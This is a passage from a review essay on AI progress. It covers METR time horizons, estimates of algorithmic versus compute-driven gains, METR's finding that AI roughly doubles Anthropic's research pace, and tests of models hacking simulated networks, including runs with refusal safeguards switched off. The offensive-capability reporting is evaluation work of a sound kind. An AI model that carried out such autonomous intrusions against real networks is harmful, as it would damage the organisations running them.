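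*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Commenters in tdo's thread pointed out that one of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. One commenter doubted that any model that year would reach even eight times GPT-5's horizon. That was a good prediction, since the longest 50% horizon METR had measured by mid-January 2026, that of Claude Opus 4.5, was about twice GPT-5's. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best was about 75%. That miss is less informative, because faulty tasks may have kept the highest possible score close to 84%.

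In 2026 the cautious forecasts failed. On January 14 Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, and two doublings in a year would have brought it to 20. Since the recent pace seemed faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

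On March 5, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, relied on a simple count instead of the 12-hour figure, which had a huge margin of error. METR's collection had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by its end, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

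*METR Time Horizons*, written soon after the January figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is some evidence against this, since it suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, but the forecast still has a year to run.

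METR's original tasks can't confirm Cotra's guess of 100 hours, because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Cotra also doubts that a horizon of several weeks would mean much. A team can split a month of programming into parts and work on them at the same time, which it can't usefully do with the repair of one small bug. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough could take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested instead measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need.

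## How much progress comes from computing power and how much from better methods

All of these forecasts extend a past trend, which could end if whatever drives it runs short. Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute (arithmetic operations) or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Compute takes money, chips and electricity, so a shortage of any of these would slow the progress that depends on compute. A better method usually costs little to use once it is found.

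Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, combine these drivers in one calculation. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better methods make each operation worth about three times as much. The product is

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has similar numbers: training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the efficiency of methods two- to sixfold.

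This calculation assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate without the growth in spending. Recent experiments cast doubt on that.

### Measuring a better method in units of compute

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match it. For example, if the old method needs 8 units of compute to reduce a language model's loss (its average prediction error) to 3.0 and the new method needs 2, the gain is 8/2 = 4. The disputed optimizer speedups of 1.1 to 1.4 are small compute-equivalent gains.

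The gain from a better method may depend on how good the model has to be. If the old method needs 1,000 units of computing power to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs 100, the gain at that level is a factor of 10. The same two methods may give a different gain at another level, but researchers long treated the gain as a single number.

The best-known estimate of how fast methods improve comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted formulas in which the loss depends on model size, the amount of training text and the date, and treated the effect of the date as the improvement in methods. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes methods 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that pace,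 they become about 22,000 times as efficient in a little under ten years.

The uncertainty is very large. Ho and colleagues first gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Their later conference version gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to progress of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Their summary, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, explains that they tried dozens of formulas and that a wide range of values fits the data. They also had to rely on models that people had already trained. Developers with more compute may also have used better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this kind of bias might reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

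### Taking a transformer apart

Experiments can avoid that problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by removing innovations one at a time. In a small modern transformer, they replaced one component, such as the optimizer or the method for tracking word order, with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

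Multiplying the gains from individual innovations, including the step from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Innovations can overlap. If two innovations both make training more stable, for example, multiplying their separate gains counts the same benefit twice.

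They did not test everything, and took some estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), about 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. These raise the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The explanation they propose is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained both designs at many sizes and fitted the formula

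L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C the compute, A a constant for each design, and 1.9 the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the gain about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments it rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 had no such effect. A transformer with components from that time had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one.

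Another change that matters more at large scale is how developers divide compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model has to be trained on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for size, so that ten times more compute would mean a model about 5.4 times as big and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Following the earlier recommendation makes little difference for small models but wastes a good deal of compute on large ones.

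Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, the step from the LSTM to the transformer gives a gain of 352 times, the better division between model size and training text 3.7 times, and everything else together 2.6 times, for a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the natural measure of each one's share is its logarithm. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain (log(352 × 3.7)/log(3,360)), and the transformer alone for 72%. The remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000 may come from better data or many small innovations that nobody has counted.

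(Genewein and colleagues give the opposite account, that improvements come largely from many small changes and not from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. For text prediction, the experiments are better evidence.)

### The rate depends on the reference method

Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but no new methods. Compared with an LSTM, its compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM uses extra compute less and less efficiently. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at 2. A forecaster who measured progress against the LSTM would report rapid exponential improvement in methods, even though only the amount of compute had changed.

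This objection is stronger than the usual warning that a trend may end, because even if gains over an old method continue as predicted, researchers may not find anything better than today's method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that there is good evidence for the importance of methods whose benefit grows with scale.

The exact numbers are much less certain than the argument. The models in the experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, the largest run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation to 2023 reaches roughly 60,000 times as many operations. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value, the total gain ranged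 from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original 22,000. The two large changes still made up most of the gain in every variation.

The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each design, and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one. They acknowledge that better settings could still narrow the gap or even change the exponents. Poor LSTM settings would inflate the estimated gain from the transformer, which makes up most of their total.

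### Whether leading companies have a secret

The experiments end with the methods of 2023 and measure only text prediction. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked instead at 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. (Neil Thompson also worked on both of the studies above, so these are not rival camps.) They fitted

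log-odds of score = constant + 0.79·log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder,

where C is again training compute. The period term stands for methods that the whole field shares, and the company term for what a developer knows and others don't, its "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

Improvements in shared methods between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. In the formula this adds 0.79 × log₁₀(7.5) = 0.69 to the log-odds, which doubles the odds and would raise a score from 30% to 46%. But the training compute of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one. They conclude that compute drives progress at the frontier and that no company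 or country is likely to keep a lead without access to more compute.

This result depends heavily on the choice of models. Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period in the study's data, but GPT-4 had already come out in March 2023 and was clearly better. Compute for the largest models normally grows about fivefold a year, or about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. If compute had grown 13-fold instead of 5,000-fold, it would have added 0.87 to the log-odds, nearly the same as the 0.69 from shared methods. Methods improved 7.5-fold in about 19 months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, so this study does not find slower progress in methods than Ho and colleagues did.

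Some companies do seem to have proprietary methods that use compute more efficiently, mostly in smaller models. To reach a given score, small developers' models needed about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft's, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek's. Some of this difference could come from practice for multiple-choice tests like MMLU-Pro. Efficiency also varied within companies, with models near the top of their company's range using compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

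Below the frontier, methods mattered more than compute. The compute that major developers needed to score 15%, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. The larger figure is based on only the most efficient model at each date, so it is probably due partly to luck and to models built for this kind of test.

### Why other estimates are higher

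The faster methods improve, the sooner other people can afford to do what only the richest companies can do now. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers what would follow if methods improved very quickly: soon after the best models could help novices make biological weapons, novices could train such models themselves. If a model costs $100 million to train today, it would cost $3.7 million in three years if better methods cut the cost threefold a year, and less than $500 if they cut it 60-fold a year.

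*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index to measure how quickly the compute needed for each level of ability has fallen. The weighted average across levels is a factor of 60 a year, and the median is 16. The analyst forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

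Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation with the ability scale they built from 38 benchmarks, and got a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the improvement in methods from METR's time horizons. It divides the growth of horizons by the effect that compute has on them when the method stays the same, then subtracts the growth of compute. Its estimate of the effect of compute comes from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, so it may not hold for others.

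| Estimate | Gain per year | What the gain refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Text prediction, reconstructed from experiments, relative to an LSTM |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | Text prediction, from published results |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 | MMLU-Pro, methods shared by the field |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | METR's time horizons |
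| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6 | Ability on many benchmarks combined |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16 to 60 | Artificial Analysis index |

The estimates based on text prediction leave out whatever developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Training models to reason is one example, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth a tenfold increase in compute. Benchmark scores include such gains, but they also rise when developers train models for the tests or when answers leak. Critics commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* raised these objections to the figure of 60, though one also thought that 3 was too low.

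Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and match it at a fraction of the cost. This saving depends on somebody having paid for the large model first, and nobody can use this method to train the best model in the world. High estimates of catch-up are therefore good evidence of how fast abilities spread, but weak evidence of how fast the best models improve.

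Close agreement between estimates can also be misleading, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures: Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about 3 times a year from an earlier paper by Gundlach and others. The last figure was based on the prices people pay to run finished models, which are different from the cost of training them.

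### AI as a researcher

AI now does part of the research that produces better methods. If it speeds that research up, methods could improve faster without more money or people. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's study of Anthropic, whose central estimate is a doubled pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

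The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

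Outsiders who saw only the released models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz notes that those models are also consistent with a single jump, at the model Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. The speedup again exceeded a careful forecaster's prediction. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Faster AI progress could have causes other than AI itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI had traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, but these cannot easily explain the current one because METR's comparison period, March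 2024 to October 2025, already includes their arrival.

Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for the 80%. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible, since a detailed account of what works would help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers of the full version could therefore still have disagreed.

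Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects to Anthropic's earlier public statement. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true number could plausibly be higher, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

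To double the pace of AI progress, AI would have to make individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra reasons that AI can speed up the search for better methods but not the growth of training compute. If each normally supplies half of the progress, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to be 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra settles on about 10, partly because the easiest ideas get used up sooner, and stresses that the number is very uncertain.

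This result depends heavily on the division between compute and methods. If methods supply only 20% of progress, as the secret-sauce study suggests for the frontier, they would have to improve six times as fast, and under the same model researchers would have to be 36 times as productive. That is hard to believe, so either methods now contribute more than that study found, or the index also reflects something else, such as better preparation for the kinds of tasks it contains.

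Anthropic staff informally report being about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's number, but METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

### If spending on compute slows

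By Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year and would grow 4.5-fold if spending stopped growing. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over 60% of the old rate. By one estimate, better methods account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If compute stopped growing altogether and methods kept improving as before, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285.

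Gundlach and colleagues' account implies a sharper slowdown, because much of the apparent improvement in methods would stop when compute stopped growing. They estimate that at a small scale of 10^16 operations, methods may have become only about 20 times as efficient in ten years, or 1.35 times a year, which is slower than hardware improved. New methods would also be harder to find, because an innovation that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small experiment, and researchers who can't afford a large one may discard it. Mertens and colleagues likewise expect progress at the frontier to slow, although smaller models could keep getting cheaper.

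AI research that speeds itself up could break this dependence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in computers or human staff. For that, two things must happen faster than new ideas become harder to find. AI must take over the remaining research tasks, or people become the bottleneck. The computing power needed to run AI must also fall, or a fixed stock of chips can't supply the growing amount of automated labour.

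The condition on tasks holds comfortably in Tadepalli's central estimate, but the one on efficiency barely does. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress could slow if that figure were below 2. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and either requirement could stop the process. The result depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

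## Claims about hacking and computer defence

Several governments and companies expect AI to change whether attackers or defenders of computers have the advantage within months or a few years. The best-known statement of this claim is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On April 7 the company announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws, and that less careful people would soon have similar models.

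In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further and declares that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived". (Booz Allen is a contractor to the US government and has cyber defence to sell.)

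Opinions differ on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other software makers early access to Mythos Preview to repair their products, and hopes this will help give defenders "a durable advantage". Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects attackers to gain more, at least at first. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. AI is better at technical problems. Before a hospital can change an old computer system, for example, staff still have to find out which wards depend on it and agree on a time to switch it off.

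Security depends heavily on how quickly attackers and defenders work. When a software maker publishes a patch to repair a flaw, attackers learn that the flaw exists and can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview cut the time needed to prepare such attacks from weeks to hours. If a company installs patches after 14 days, attackers who need three weeks are too late, but attackers who need five hours can use the flaw for almost the whole 14 days. AI could also help the company install patches within hours, which would remove most of that exposure, or help the software maker find the flaw before releasing the software.

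### Detectors that worked only in the laboratory

Security researchers have long doubted machine-learning results in their own field. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone used machine learning to detect intruders in real networks, even though many papers had reported good scores. They attributed this partly to mistakes being more serious in security than elsewhere. An online shop loses little from a bad recommendation, but a security analyst has to investigate every false alarm.

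Attacks are also rare, which makes false alarms far more common than a good score suggests. If a share r of all events are attacks, and a detector catches a share S of the attacks and raises a false alarm on a share F of the harmless events, then the share of its alarms that are real is

rS/(rS + (1 − r)F).

Suppose that 10 events in a million are attacks, and that the detector catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in a thousand is real. A paper could truthfully report that this detector is 99% accurate. (Stefan Axelsson had made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000.)

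Sommer and Paxson added that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, while many researchers wanted it to find attacks unlike any seen before. Researchers were also still testing their detectors on network recordings about ten years old. Sommer and Paxson still recommended using machine learning for narrow, well-understood threats.

*TESSERACT* (2019), by Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues, found that many detectors of malicious apps had been trained on apps newer than some of those they were tested on. Researchers usually divide their collection at random, so a detector may train on apps from 2016 and then be tested on apps from 2014. Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,000 Android apps from three years, trained each detector only on the older ones and kept the share of malicious apps realistic. They measured F1, which combines the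 share of alarms that are right (P) with the share of malicious apps caught (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Under these conditions, the F1 of one well-known detector fell from about 0.9 to below 0.6. Part of this loss is unavoidable because criminals keep changing their software, but customers need to know about it.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues looked for such mistakes across the field, checking 30 papers from ten years of leading conferences for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, some of the data did not represent the real problem, and in 73% the detector had learned from information it would not have in practice. For example, researchers often collect harmless apps from Google's own shop and most malicious ones from elsewhere, so a detector can score well by recognising the shop.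 Arp and colleagues showed that weak baselines were a problem here too. A simple statistical rule detected one network of hijacked devices at least as well as a set of neural networks designed for the job.

The largest fall in scores came in a test of programs that look for flaws in source code. Yangruibo Ding and colleagues built a dataset called PrimeVul in 2024 because older datasets had many wrong labels and included some of the same code in both the training and test data. A language model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68.26% on the older BigVul dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul. About 3% of the functions in PrimeVul are flawed, so tossing a coin for each one would give an F1 of 5% to 6%. GPT-4 did little better than chance at telling a flawed function from its repaired version.

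By 2026 language models were finding thousands of software flaws, although a reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that they were bad at it. PrimeVul correctly showed that the detectors of its time performed poorly, but those detectors examined one function at a time. The newer systems are agents that can read a whole program and run it to test for suspected flaws.

### An audit of 72 papers

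Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), again including Arp and Quiring, carried out a similar audit for language models in *Chasing Shadows*. They took all 72 papers that met their criteria from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and had two reviewers check each one for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found.

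The most common pitfall, fully present in 73.6% of the papers, was failing to state exactly which version of a model the researchers had used. This omission makes a result hard to repeat but doesn't inflate it. The choice of version can still matter a great deal. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same hate-speech detection test on three versions of GPT-4, the share of hateful posts that the model caught ranged from 41% to 82%.

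Contamination bears more directly on claims of progress. The reviewers found or suspected it in 47 papers. In 27 of those, they had no direct evidence, but the test data had been online before the model's training ended, so the model had probably seen it. When the researchers deliberately included a fifth of the test data in a flaw detector's training, its F1 rose by 8 to 11 points. A leak of that size could account for a new method's entire advantage over an old one, but not for a fall like the one on PrimeVul.

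Other pitfalls make models look worse than they are. About 49% of flawed functions exceed 512 tokens, a common limit for flaw detectors, so detectors with that limit never receive the end of the code. Evertz and colleagues also found the most pitfalls in research on detecting and repairing flaws, the two subjects that matter most for the claim about attackers and defenders.

### The Mythos findings and their critics

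Most of these objections do not apply to Mythos Preview's showcase findings, because the model was searching real programs for flaws nobody had reported. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both programs confirmed the flaws by repairing them. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence of the same improvement. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

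Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's larger claim, that there were "thousands" of flaws. The company wrote in April that more than 99% of them were still unpatched, so it responsibly withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

One of the first independent checks was disappointing. Curl is a program for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had expected a Mythos report with a long list of vulnerabilities, but the one he received listed only five, all described as "confirmed". According to his article *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Three were false alarms, and the team did not count the other as a vulnerability.

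Five findings, only one of them correct, are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, since the true share of correct findings could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Curl is also an unusually hard program to find flaws in, because so many people have already searched it. But the case shows that the flaws a model calls confirmed can include false ones, which take maintainers hours to check.

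A second group of critics asked whether Mythos was special. Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap models with downloadable weights had recovered much of the analysis behind Anthropic's showcase examples, and concluded that the expert system around a model matters more than the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Gary Marcus were among those who cited the article.

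However, the small models had a much easier task. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE had shown them which part of the code to examine and given them hints about the flaw. Mythos had to search a whole operating system. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* added that the models had raised correct alarms in 18 out of 18 tests on flawed code, but also false alarms in 12 out of 18 tests on code without the flaw. At those rates, if one piece of code in every thousand were flawed, the formula for rare attacks implies that an engineer would have to check nearly 670 alarms to find one real flaw. So the experiment does not show that small models could have made the discoveries.

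Fort has better evidence for the claim that Mythos had rivals. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort called the experiments with tiny models toys and distinguished them from AISLE's full product. Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's product found three more after Anthropic had finished searching, and that the FreeBSD security team confirmed all three. This does not prove that AISLE's system is better, because it was credited only with flaws that Mythos had missed, and nobody has reported how many of Mythos's flaws it would have found. It does suggest that many flaws remained after the first search. If so, defenders can't expect one thorough search to leave attackers no flaws to exploit.

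### Independent tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025.

The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One, called The Last Ones, represents a small company's network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the network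 had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

When a task has many steps, counting only finished runs also makes progress look more sudden than it is, as exact-match scoring does with long sums. The average number of completed steps is therefore a better measure of the pace of improvement, though the victim of an attack will care only about the finished runs.

The AI Security Institute measures the pace of progress by a time horizon, much as METR does for software. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, estimated from the institute's short exercises. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, the first rate would make the horizon 8 times as long and the second about 34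 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster trend.

The faster rate does not depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that the institute calculates from METR's software tasks. The evidence is much weaker for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, few experts have been timed on those, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, so its results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

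Other tests of hacking had the same problem by the summer. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, co-founder of a company that builds attacking agents for security tests. Slater's agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 his team considered them "totally saturated". US federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

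noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. On a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%. Contamination may have raised the first score, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, the saturated score was a poor guide to how the model does on current software. But a model that can exploit 39% of the recent flaws in a test is a concern for anyone who is slow to install patches.

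Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels, which describe difficulty for people, are a poor guide to difficulty for AI. The results support a claim of fast progress, but a reader who saw only the 63% would get a very different idea of the model from one who saw only the zero.

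### The Zero Energy range

The best answer so far to the complaint about undefended targets came on December 1, 2026. The AI Security Institute had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weakness that the designers had planted for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route.

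GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is not a plausible explanation for this difference. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs very probably has a true success rate above 70% under those conditions. By contrast, chance alone could easily explain why an updated version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the first version in three of ten.

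The cost of running such models had been another reason for doubt. At Anthropic's April prices, 100 million tokens, the most the institute allowed for an attempt on The Last Ones, would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Few organisations could hire a skilled attacker for a day at that price, so cost is no longer a reason for doubt about targets like this one.

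Some of the other doubts still apply. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in its setup gave the model a head start. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. The test is therefore weak evidence of what the public can do with the released version, and it does not show whether alert defenders would have stopped the attack within those 15 hours.

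In August, OpenAI said it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI has since rated both models Critical in its own assessment of their danger, and the institute's results support that rating. The institute had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer.

### Broken keys and proven software

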